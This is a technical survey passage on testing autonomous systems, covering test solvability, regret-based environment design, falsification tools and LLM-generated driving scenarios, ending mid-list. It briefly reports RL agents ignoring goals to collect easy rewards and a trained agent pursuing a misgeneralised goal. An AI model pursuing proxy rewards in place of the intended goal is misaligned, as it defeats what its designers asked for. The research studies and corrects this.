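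Small differences between drivers matter because the boundary between passable and impossible tests is sharp. Tran and colleagues use a Japanese industry standard in which the driver takes 1.15 seconds to judge a hazard and start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared. From 20 kilometres per hour, this driver needs about 10 metres to stop. The UN driver reacts sooner but brakes less strongly, and at full braking needs about 8 metres. In one of Tran and colleagues' scenarios, an oncoming car makes a U-turn in front of the car under test. The reference driver crashes if the cars are 15 metres apart when the turn begins, but not if they are 16 metres apart.

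They used this boundary to choose tests directly, without a search, by picking U-turns and swerves just on its avoidable side. Across several driving systems, 176 of 426 runs ended in a collision, but in every scenario at least one system had a run without a collision. This is good evidence that the tests were solvable, because it comes from complete driving systems and not just an idealised driver.

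A reference driver's crash doesn't prove that a test is impossible, because a car that steers or reacts faster might still pass. On recordings of a German roundabout, the main reference driver in the CARS study avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. Xiao and colleagues point out that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to resolve conflicts on a curved road. A tester who discards the other 42.5% of these tests as impossible may be discarding fair ones, including some that would separate a good system from an excellent one.

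Checking more of the available options reduces this problem. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues generate a set of possible paths for the car and identify which are safe from different starting times. If one of these paths is safe, the tester can show that the test is passable without assuming a particular driver. If none is, a safe path may still exist outside the generated set.

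The flow-based method has a similar limitation, because its guarantee applies only to the graph. If the graph contains a passage that the real robot cannot fit through, the only remaining route may be unusable. The method also assumes that a robot that meets a blocked passage can go back and try another. This assumption can fail when fuel is limited, because a robot that discovers a block only on arrival may no longer have enough fuel for a route that was open at the start. The thesis chapter suggests revealing such blocks while the robot still has enough fuel for another route, or checking that a route remains from every point where the robot could meet one.

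### What unsolvable tests are still good for

Discarding every unsolvable test would hide how a system behaves when it cannot succeed. For example, when a crash is unavoidable, one car may hit the obstacle at 50 kilometres per hour and another at 20. The first car has more than six times as much kinetic energy per kilogram at impact.

A robot sealed in a room can still obey its safety rules. A good robot would stop or ask for help, while a bad one might try to force its way through or wander until its battery ran out. Graebener and colleagues require the tester to leave a route open, so their tests cannot show which of these a robot would do.

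A tester can keep these cases in a separate set and score them by the harm that results instead of by pass or fail. For car crashes, the tester can still compare the system with a reference driver. Xiao and colleagues report average collision speeds of about 18 to 22 kilometres per hour, depending on the model, in the crashes that their reference models could not prevent. If a system hits the other car much faster than the reference driver does in the same scenario, it has a fault worth investigating, even though neither could avoid the crash.

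## What changes when the tester maximises regret instead of failure?

A tester that maximises regret avoids impossible tests because their regret is zero. It doesn't need a map of the open routes or a model of a careful driver to do this, but it must estimate the best achievable score.

Most work on this idea concerns training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced unsupervised environment design, in which a program called the teacher generates practice levels for a learning agent. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and the teacher fills them in. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its policy to earn more reward. As the agent improves, the teacher chooses new levels.

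### Two objectives for the teacher

The simplest teacher picks levels at random, a method called domain randomisation. Other teachers use the agent's return *V*(π), the total reward that it can expect on a level. A teacher can minimise the return, which is the same as maximising −*V*(π), or it can maximise the regret, *V*(π\*) − *V*(π), where π\* is the best policy for that level. Three mazes show the difference:

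| Maze | Best return, *V*(π\*) | Agent's return, *V*(π) | −*V*(π) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demanding: a long, winding route | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Trivial: the goal is in plain view | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |

The return-minimising teacher picks the impossible maze, because no other maze has a higher −*V*(π). It never has to change its choice, and the agent learns nothing because it gets no reward whatever it does. The regret-maximising teacher picks the demanding maze. Once the agent has mastered that maze, its regret there falls to zero and the teacher has to pick another.

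Dennis and colleagues saw the same contrast with a simulated one-legged robot, where the teacher could apply extra forces to the robot's joints. Once the limit on these forces rose to match the robot's own strength, the return-minimising teacher drove the reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximising teacher kept the task feasible.

When an agent fails two solvable levels, maximising regret can select the easier one. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and failing earns 0. Suppose the agent has 250 steps and fails two mazes, one with a 20-step solution and one with a 100-step solution. Its regret is 0.93 on the short maze and 0.64 on the long one, so maximising regret selects the short one. This suits a learner, which needs levels just beyond its current ability. A tester who uses the same method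 will first find failures on levels where the agent could have earned the most reward.

Regret also leads to a different choice of policy. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. A has the better worst-case score. But A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so B is the minimax-regret policy, the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

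They prove a general version of this result. Suppose every outcome is a success or a failure, and the gap in score between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. If some policy passes every solvable level, then every minimax-regret policy does too. This is because such a policy has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, whereas failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap.

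### PAIRED: a second agent stands in for the best policy

The best policy for a level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a second learning agent, the antagonist, which is on the teacher's side. The agent that they actually want to train is the protagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), repeats four steps:

1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid with 169 free cells.
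2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist adjust to raise this number, and the protagonist adjusts to lower it.

Both agents score zero in an impossible maze, so the teacher gets no reward. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist catches up, the teacher has to build harder mazes.

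Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on unseen mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a map called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained with the return-minimising teacher and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On a map called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never succeeded.

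In theory, PAIRED yields a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium where neither the protagonist nor the teacher and antagonist together can do better by changing strategy. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, because neural networks control both sides. Their teacher instead adjusts the probability of choosing each level from a fixed list, with a bonus for spreading probability across the levels. They prove that a version of this method converges, but only to a point where neither side can do much better by making small changes. The practical version beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

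### How estimates of regret go wrong

If the antagonist also fails a level, PAIRED assigns it zero regret, even if a better agent could have passed. A demanding maze can therefore get the same score as an impossible one, which can stall training from the start. Dennis and colleagues tried a teacher that chose the contents of the grid one cell at a time. The solved mazes had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual design. They suspect that this teacher's random early mazes were mostly impossible, so both agents scored zero and the teacher had nothing to learn from.

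A more direct approach is to train a fresh policy on every level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, Lanier and colleagues' FARR, and notes that it gives better estimates but covers fewer levels. For tasks where the agent only has to avoid something bad, the same paper proposes training a classifier to recognise feasible levels. The classifier can replace the best policy and takes less computation, since the best policy avoids the danger on every feasible level.

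Other methods do without an antagonist. Prioritised level replay, or PLR, generates random levels, scores them and returns to those with the highest scores. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels. Both usually rely on the agent's value function, its learned prediction of future reward, and on one of two scores:

- **Maximum Monte Carlo** subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. If the agent has never had a good run there, the score is too low.
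- **Positive value loss** averages the moments at which a run turned out better than predicted, and counts disappointments as zero. A level that the agent always fails produces few pleasant surprises, so it tends to score low.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both scores on a simulated robot that navigates with laser range readings, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate but was unrelated to *p*(1 − *p*), the score that favours levels the robot passes about half the time. Positive value loss was weakly related to *p*(1 − *p*), but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. They attribute these results to poor value predictions, which arise because the robot sees only a little of its surroundings at a time.

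To find out whether regret itself was the problem, they also trained robots on levels they knew to be solvable, choosing those with a high failure rate, 1 − *p*. On a solvable pass-or-fail level, 1 − *p* is close to the true regret. This worked about as well as selecting by *p*(1 − *p*). When they allowed unsolvable levels too, selecting by 1 − *p* performed badly because it favoured the unsolvable ones. Without the check for solvability, maximising 1 − *p* is the same as minimising the return.

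### Levels on which no learning is possible

Even a perfect estimate of regret can mislead the teacher. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, while the best policy for each maze earns 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it for both mazes at once.

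If the regret-maximising teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward and therefore the regret is at most 0.9, it will still choose each T-maze half the time, even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. This is still optimal by the minimax-regret rule, because the largest regret cannot fall below 1.

The problem arises because π\* is a different policy for each level, so it behaves as if it knew which level it was in. Beukman and colleagues keep this definition but continue after the usual procedure would have stopped:

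1. Train the agent until its largest regret is as low as possible.
2. Freeze its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far, where a situation is a whole history of observations and actions.
3. Let a new teacher choose from the remaining levels, while the agent learns only in situations that are not frozen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no levels are left.

In the example, the agent first learns to guess in the T-mazes, then moves on to ordinary mazes, which look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that the extra rounds never increase the overall worst-case regret. Each round also lowers the worst regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

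One test of the method, ReMiDi, used a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. The agent can see the answer in some levels but not in others, where the rewards are ten times larger. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, compared with at most 2 when it is visible, so PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels. Neither method did better than chance on those levels. When the answer was visible, the agent trained with ReMiDi always picked the right lever, while the one trained with PLR often failed. Another test used four simulated walking robots, and some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. ReMiDi's average scores ranged from 193 to 344, and PLR's from −50 to 126.

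These experiments show that the problem can occur, but Beukman and colleagues designed them to produce it, and they say it has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. The method also requires knowing which histories are possible in which levels. This is easy in a lever game but much harder for a robot with noisy sensors. Teoh and colleagues address the same problem by scoring levels for novelty as well as regret, so the teacher also favours levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations.

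### Selecting levels by success rate

The method of Rutherford and colleagues selects levels by *p*(1 − *p*), which does not involve π\*. By default, it runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of kept levels and new random ones before choosing again. The extra runs take little time in a fast simulator but could take a long time in a slow one.

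This score also has the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses left or right at random passes each T-maze half the time, so both mazes get the highest possible score.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) combines this score with a language model that writes code for new levels of Craftax, a game of exploration, gathering and combat. The program picks a level that the agent passes at least half the time, as long as the agent passes each existing variation of it less than a quarter of the time. It favours levels with a high *p*(1 − *p*). The language model then receives the agent's results and writes a new variation. Agents trained this way scored 17% higher on average than those trained with the strongest earlier method, and won some late-game fights that no agents from earlier methods won.

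Mitsides and colleagues also found that agents sometimes ignored a level's goal and collected easy rewards instead. This lowered the success rate and made the level look too hard, even though the agent was not attempting the goal. They fixed this by making the reward for completing the goal larger than the others. A tester who relies on pass rates could make the same mistake with any system that has several sources of reward.

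### A regret estimate that penalises unsolvable levels

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed a new estimate of regret called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Suppose an agent's predicted return is 0.3 at the start of a maze. It walks to a spot where the prediction is 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and the prediction drops to 0.2. If the predictions are correct and the maze involves no chance, some policy could have earned at least 0.8 by taking the same route to that spot and continuing from there. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. MNA averages these shortfalls over the run.

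An overoptimistic prediction can give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues assign a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

They tested MNA on mazes that can contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. The table gives the average success rate on eight hand-designed mazes that require the key:

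| Score used to choose training levels | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 3% | 45% |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 29% | 72% |
| MNA | 84% | 90% |

Agents trained on random levels reached 52%, and those trained on levels selected by *p*(1 − *p*) reached 68%. Three of the four combinations with the older scores therefore did worse than no selection. A bad estimate of regret can harm training by directing it away from the levels that matter.

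Mead and colleagues also built a teacher that fills in the maze only as the agent sees it, which makes each level a reactive test. With MNA, this teacher reached 93%. On larger training mazes of 21 by 21 cells it reached 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, but training took about four times as long.

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, however, Maximum Monte Carlo produced better agents than MNA when combined with PLR or ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score designed to pick out rare hard levels is less useful there.

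### Finding the levels that reveal a wrong goal

A regret-maximising teacher can also expose an agent that has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, July 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, usually in the top-left corner of its maze. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner does well until the cheese is somewhere else. This kind of failure, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

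Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training level out of a hundred. Always running to the corner then lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01, so training on random levels may never correct this behaviour. But the mouse's regret in one of those rare levels can be close to 1, so a regret-maximising teacher will select those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument. If the share of revealing levels is at most ε, a policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still earn an average return in training within ε of the best possible. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns an average return within ε of the best possible on *any* mix of the available levels. The second result assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no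 single policy can avoid.

In the experiments, revealing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the random levels. There were three tasks:

- **Cheese in the corner**, as described above.
- **Cheese on a dish**, where the mouse may learn to seek the dish.
- **Keys and chests**, where the mouse earns rewards by opening chests. Keys are usually scarce, so it may learn to collect more of them than it needs.

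With random levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the share of revealing levels was at least about 10% in the corner and chest tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. With every regret-based method, it learned the right goal in the corner task at a share of 1%. With ACCEL, it learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share tested, down to 0.001%, when ACCEL used the exact best score for each level.

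In the chest task, ACCEL did worse than random levels when it estimated the best score as the highest return the mouse had achieved on the level. The revealing levels contained three chests instead of ten, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret was too low. The method also depends on the reward being correct in these rare levels. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the corner, the teacher would have found no regret in those levels.

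### Testing a system that no longer learns

A tester can run a regret-maximising search on a finished system by leaving out the training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes MADRID, a method that repeatedly alters levels and keeps a varied set on which a reference policy outscores the system by the widest margin. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that MADRID found a broad set of situations in which TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football, makes tactical mistakes.

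The reference policies may not be optimal, so the margin is only a lower bound on the regret. A large margin is still strong evidence that the system could have done better. If a reference policy passes a test that the system fails, a recording of the successful run shows that the test is solvable. We learn little from a margin of zero, because the test may be impossible or just too hard for the reference policies. In that case, the tester can use a method that is too slow for most training, such as training a new policy on each of the few most important tests.

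Irreducible regret can still cause a tester to report a fault wrongly in a finished system, even when the reference policy has the same sensors. For example, a reference trained only on the left-hand T-maze will always turn left, so a system that has to guess will look faulty. The fair comparison is with a single reference policy that has to handle both mazes.

The score *p*(1 − *p*) is less useful here, because it is zero on any test that the system always fails. The minimax-regret theorems describe policies trained in a particular way, so they give no guarantee about a system that someone else has built.

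Rutherford and colleagues offer a simple way to measure how a trained agent performs on the levels it finds hardest. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels and run the agent ten times on each. They then select a chosen percentage of levels with the worst results and measure the agent's success rate on these in a second set of runs, because some levels may have scored badly by chance in the first. But a sample of this size will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs in only one level in a million.

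## How are failing tests found by searching a simulator?

A regret-maximising search needs a reference policy to compare the system with, but falsification does not, because it searches only for a run with negative robustness.

The search is a loop:

1. propose an input;
2. simulate the system with it;
3. compute the robustness of the run;
4. stop if the robustness is negative, and otherwise return to step 1.

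The loop also ends when the tester reaches the limit on simulations. Falsification tools differ mainly in how they use past results to choose the next input. Robustness is computed from minimums and maximums over time, so it changes abruptly in places and can have many separate low points. Most tools therefore use search methods that need only its value, not its slope.

### Ten numbers and a speed limit

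The earlier robustness example, a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, comes from the automatic-transmission benchmark of the ARCH-COMP competition, where the requirement is called AT1. The car starts from rest, and its inputs are the throttle and the brake.

A driver can move the pedals in infinitely many ways, so the tester has to describe the movement with a few numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven for the throttle, from 0 to 100, and three for the brake, from 0 to 325. The numbers set each pedal's position at evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, and a smooth curve joins the positions. A test is a list of these ten numbers, and its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

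| Throttle settings | Brake | Highest speed in the first 20 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 throughout | 119.6 | +0.42 |
| 100 throughout | 0 throughout | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The third throttle setting applies at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. In the first test, the driver therefore starts to ease off after 16.7 seconds, and the throttle is down to about 65 by 20 seconds. This keeps the car just below the limit. A search that starts from this near miss can find the failure by raising the fourth setting.

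### How the search chooses the next input

Simulated annealing is a simple method. It makes a random change to the current input and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It occasionally accepts a change that raises the robustness, which helps it escape local minima. ATheNA, one of the competition tools, combines this method with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT1, the handwritten score favours a high throttle for the first 17 seconds and a low brake for the first 25.

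Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it uses more computation to choose each test. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untried input, the model gives a predicted robustness and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search picks an input with low predicted robustness, high uncertainty or some of both. After a few runs of AT1, for example, the model might predict that more throttle early on lowers the robustness, and the search would try higher settings.

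Another approach is to build a surrogate, a cheap imitation of the simulator, and search that instead. FReaK is one such tool. According to Khandait and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. It fits a linear model to data from a few simulations. To make a linear model fit a nonlinear machine, it adds up to 20 new variables computed from the original ones.
2. It computes which states this model can reach.
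3. An optimisation solver finds the reachable path with the lowest robustness.
4. FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real simulator. If the system passes, FReaK adds the new data and fits the model again.

The last step is essential because the surrogate can fail where the real system would not.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool, CRLFal, in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the inputs while the simulation is running. At each step, the agent earns a reward based on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. CRLFal found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average.

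### The scale problem

The tendency of signals with large values to dominate robustness can mislead a search. The requirement AT6a states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four. To break it, the tester has to keep the engine slow and still get the car past 35 early on. The robustness is the larger of two terms:

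max(top engine speed − 3,000, 35 − top car speed in the first 4 s)

| Top engine speed (rpm) | Top car speed in the first 4 s | Engine term | Car term | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 | −5 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 3,100 | 20 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| 2,900 | 40 | −100 | −5 | −5 |

The first two runs score the same, although the car is fast enough in only one of them. The third run scores much better than the first, even though the car is now too slow. The search will therefore reduce the throttle to lower the engine speed. The scale problem is that the car's speed has almost no influence until the engine is close to 3,000 rpm.

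ForeSee, another competition tool, avoids comparing the two signals. It treats the specification as a tree, with the "if" and "then" conditions on separate branches. It measures the margin for one chosen condition and checks the others only as true or false. It chooses this condition by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different branches and gradually runs more simulations on the promising ones. A numerical optimiser then searches for an input that breaks the chosen condition.

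The competition results suggest that this helps. With inputs that change in steps, ForeSee needed an average of 57, 172 and 108 simulations in 2025 to break AT6a and two similar requirements, while random sampling needed 157, 472 and 327. ForeSee needed more simulations in 2026 (108, 252 and 149), but still fewer than random sampling.

### What the competition results show

In ARCH-COMP, each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. The organisers report how many runs found a failure and how many simulations the successful runs needed.

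In 2025, the tools' results differed widely on AT1, one of ten automatic-transmission requirements. Random sampling never found a test that violated it, and neither did ATheNA, despite its handwritten hint. ForeSee succeeded in five runs out of ten. FalCAuN and FReaK succeeded in every run. FalCAuN, which allows only three throttle positions and two brake positions, took 448 simulations, while FReaK took an average of 4.8. The Bayesian optimiser ConBO-LS found no violation, but it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements.

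FReaK had the best 2025 result on 20 of the 21 specifications that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used for comparison. But Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because some tools need tedious tuning for each experiment and not every team covered every requirement. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and the organisers again named no winner.

How the tester describes the inputs can matter as much as the search method. The requirement AT51 states, roughly, that the gearbox must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the category where teams choose the shape of the inputs, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations. In the category that requires stepped inputs, it found one in every run, after about 21 simulations on average, probably because sudden jumps in the throttle cause rapid gear changes. Stepped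 inputs had the opposite effect for AT52, the same rule for second gear, where the average rose from 4 simulations to 74.

### A language model as the search algorithm

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to propose inputs for the simulator. The prompt contains the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of up to ten recent runs. The model outputs one new input, the simulator runs it, and the tool adds the result to the prompt.

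For each past run, the prompt also gives the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. For AT1, this is when the car is fastest in the first 20 seconds. A nested requirement might be that the gap between two cars must reach 15 at some point in every 30-second window. The tool then finds the window whose largest gap is smallest. The critical time is the moment of that largest gap, because a smaller gap there would lower the robustness.

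LLM-Falsifier was tested with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in ten runs on each of 21 specifications, and compared with the best 2025 competition results. It came first on 14, including two ties, and found a failing test for six on the first simulation in every run. It found no failing test for four: AT51, AT54, a steam condenser (SC) and one version of a requirement for a levitating magnet (NNβ). To save money, each run was capped at 100 simulations instead of the competition's 1,500, so the tool might have found failing tests for some of these four with more simulations.

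The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT6a: engine speed and car speed | 10 (74.4) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (3.3) |
| AT51: shifts into first gear | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| AT54: shifts into fourth gear | 3 (932) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
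| NN: levitating magnet | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| CC4: gap between two cars | 0 | 10 (176.7) | 5 (58.6) |

The gear requirements are difficult because gears are whole numbers. A run in which the gearbox leaves first gear after 2.6 seconds, just within the rule, scores the same as one in which it stays there for ten seconds. The score therefore doesn't distinguish near misses, so it can't guide the search toward a failure. On the magnet requirement NN, LLM-Falsifier did clearly worse than random sampling.

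Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested how much signal names help. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one run out of ten. With the names and the specification, it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. An open-weight model's written reasoning for AT1 began, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." But the smaller model succeeded less often with the extra information on CC5, another requirement for a line of cars. It broke CC5 in all ten runs without the names and in only five with them.

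A language model's understanding of the signals cannot explain every success. Without any names or a specification, the smaller model still found a test that violated NNx, another magnet requirement, on its first simulation, whereas FReaK needed 192 simulations on average. Perhaps language models tend to start with round or extreme numbers, and one of these happened to work.

The models' training data may also have contained the answers. The automatic-transmission benchmark has been public for about ten years, and the competition reports include ATheNA's handwritten hints. The experiment with the names does not rule this out, because the names also make the benchmark easier to recognise.

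GLLMPro, a similar tool that uses GPT-5, took part in the 2026 competition with stepped inputs. Khandait and colleagues report that it broke AT1 on the first simulation in all ten runs, but needed more simulations than random sampling on AT51 (an average of 36 versus 21) and AT54 (161 versus 48). The two tools therefore have similar strengths and weaknesses.

A search can use fewer simulations and still take longer. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier took an average of 82 seconds per round on the automatic-transmission tests. This delay matters little if one simulation takes an hour, but a fast simulator could run many random tests in that time.

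### Hard to find does not mean subtle

Random sampling found no failing test for AT1 in ten runs totaling 15,000 simulations. Yet the failing test is simply to hold the accelerator to the floor, which a person would probably try first.

Random sampling misses this test because it lies in a corner of the test space. Suppose a failure requires the first three throttle settings to be in the top tenth of their range and the first two brake settings to be in the bottom tenth. On average, only one random input in 100,000 meets all five conditions. But testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of the ten settings takes only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, which fits within the competition's budget of 1,500.

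The number of simulations needed to find a failure is therefore a poor measure of how subtle the failure is, because it depends heavily on the search method and on how the tester describes the inputs. A tester should try the obvious extreme inputs before using a sophisticated search.

### Language models as authors of scenarios

The tools above adjust numbers within a situation that a person has set up. Language models can also write the situation itself, including the road layout and what the other vehicles do.

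In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA's reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. They selected 235 crashes that their simulator could reproduce reasonably well and sorted them into 20 groups. For each group, GPT-5.2 rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator, turned it into settings such as speeds and starting distances, and revised the settings if a trial run produced no collision.

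Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the intended road type, vehicle movements and presence or absence of roadworks. Four caused a collision without revision. In 14 of the other 16, one revision reduced the smallest distance between the vehicles.

All four immediate collisions were in scenarios with roadworks, which the language model had added to one of them by mistake. Parashar and Fan observe that the simple rule-based driver they tested often hit traffic cones, so the four collisions may reflect a single weakness. The crash records still helped to reveal it, because a standard test that varies only the speeds of two cars would not include cones.

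GPT-5.2 invented events when a crash report lacked detail and changed others to suit the simulator, so the scenarios are not reconstructions of real crashes. In their main results, Parashar and Fan don't compare these scenarios with random or hand-designed ones, so those results don't show how much the crash records improved the tests.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) started instead from a description of the robot, its requirements and its operational design domain (the conditions in which the robot should work). The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model designed the room, a second criticised the design, and the first revised it. Both models ran on a laptop. If the robot did badly in simulation, the first model wrote a similar scenario; otherwise,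 it tried something new.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the language models' scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each scenario 50 times. The robot collided more often and completed fewer runs in the language models' scenarios than in the random ones. In one of the worst, with obstacles packed around the starting point, the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs.

However, the language models mostly chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. The random scenarios had 1 to 20 tiles, with 1 to 10 obstacles in one set and 5 to 10 in the other. The extra failures may therefore come from more obstacles and longer tasks instead of clever placement. Random scenarios with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the language models' layouts also exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles.

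The random scenarios covered the room more evenly, while the language models tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods. They also found that the robot did not recognise when it was boxed in, and either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside. Some of the failures may therefore come from layouts that the robot could not have completed.

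### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a search finds no failure, we know only that the system passed the tests it was given in that simulator. If *N* independent random tests all pass, we can also be 95% confident that the share of failing inputs is below about 3/*N*. This limit is 3% after 100 passes and 0.02% after 15,000.

This limit applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and people may use the system very differently. The 15,000 random tests of AT1 suggest that less than 0.02% of the random inputs would break the speed limit. But drivers sometimes floor the accelerator, so the failure could be much more common on the road.

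The simple formula does not work for a guided search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Part-X, which entered the 2025 competition, tries to solve this problem. It divides the test space into regions, fits Gaussian processes to the results and estimates a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that fail.

These estimates can be wrong. Part-X found no failures for AT51 or for an F-16 jet's ground-collision avoidance system, and it put the upper limit on the share of failing inputs at zero for both. However, FReaK found failures for both requirements in every run, and it found the F-16 failure on its first simulation. Part-X also reported an upper limit of zero for CCx, a requirement for five cars, after finding failures in nine of its ten runs. An upper limit of zero therefore does not prove that a system is safe, although the share of failing inputs may be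 extremely small in these cases.

Trying several kinds of search gives better evidence than running one for longer, because each kind misses different failures. LLM-Falsifier missed gear failures that FReaK found within a few simulations, and random sampling easily broke a magnet requirement that LLM-Falsifier almost never broke. Even agreement between tools leaves some doubt. No tool in the 2025 competition broke SB2, an artificial benchmark built from a neural network, and the 2026 results list no failure for it either. These results do not show whether SB2 is safe or just hard to break with the methods the teams used.

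## How are likely failures found when failures are rare?

A search for the lowest robustness may return a failure that will practically never happen, because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure.

Finding likely failures requires a probability model of the disturbances. A test *d* is now a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step, and *p*(*d*) is its probability. For continuous quantities such as distances, *p* is a probability density, which only shows the relative likelihood of sequences. The tester looks for the test with the highest *p*(*d*) among those that the system fails.

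Suppose a robot's position sensor makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot hits an obstacle if one reading is wrong by 50 centimetres, or if five readings in a row are wrong by 15 centimetres in the same direction. Each error lowers the logarithm of the probability density by half the square of its size in standard deviations. The total drop is 12.5 for the single large error and about 5.6 for the five small ones, so the five small errors are about 970 times as likely. A falsifier might still return the large error if it caused the deeper collision.

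### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances while the system under test runs its own controller. The agent's reward has three parts:

- a constant *R*, zero or positive, if the run ends in a failure;
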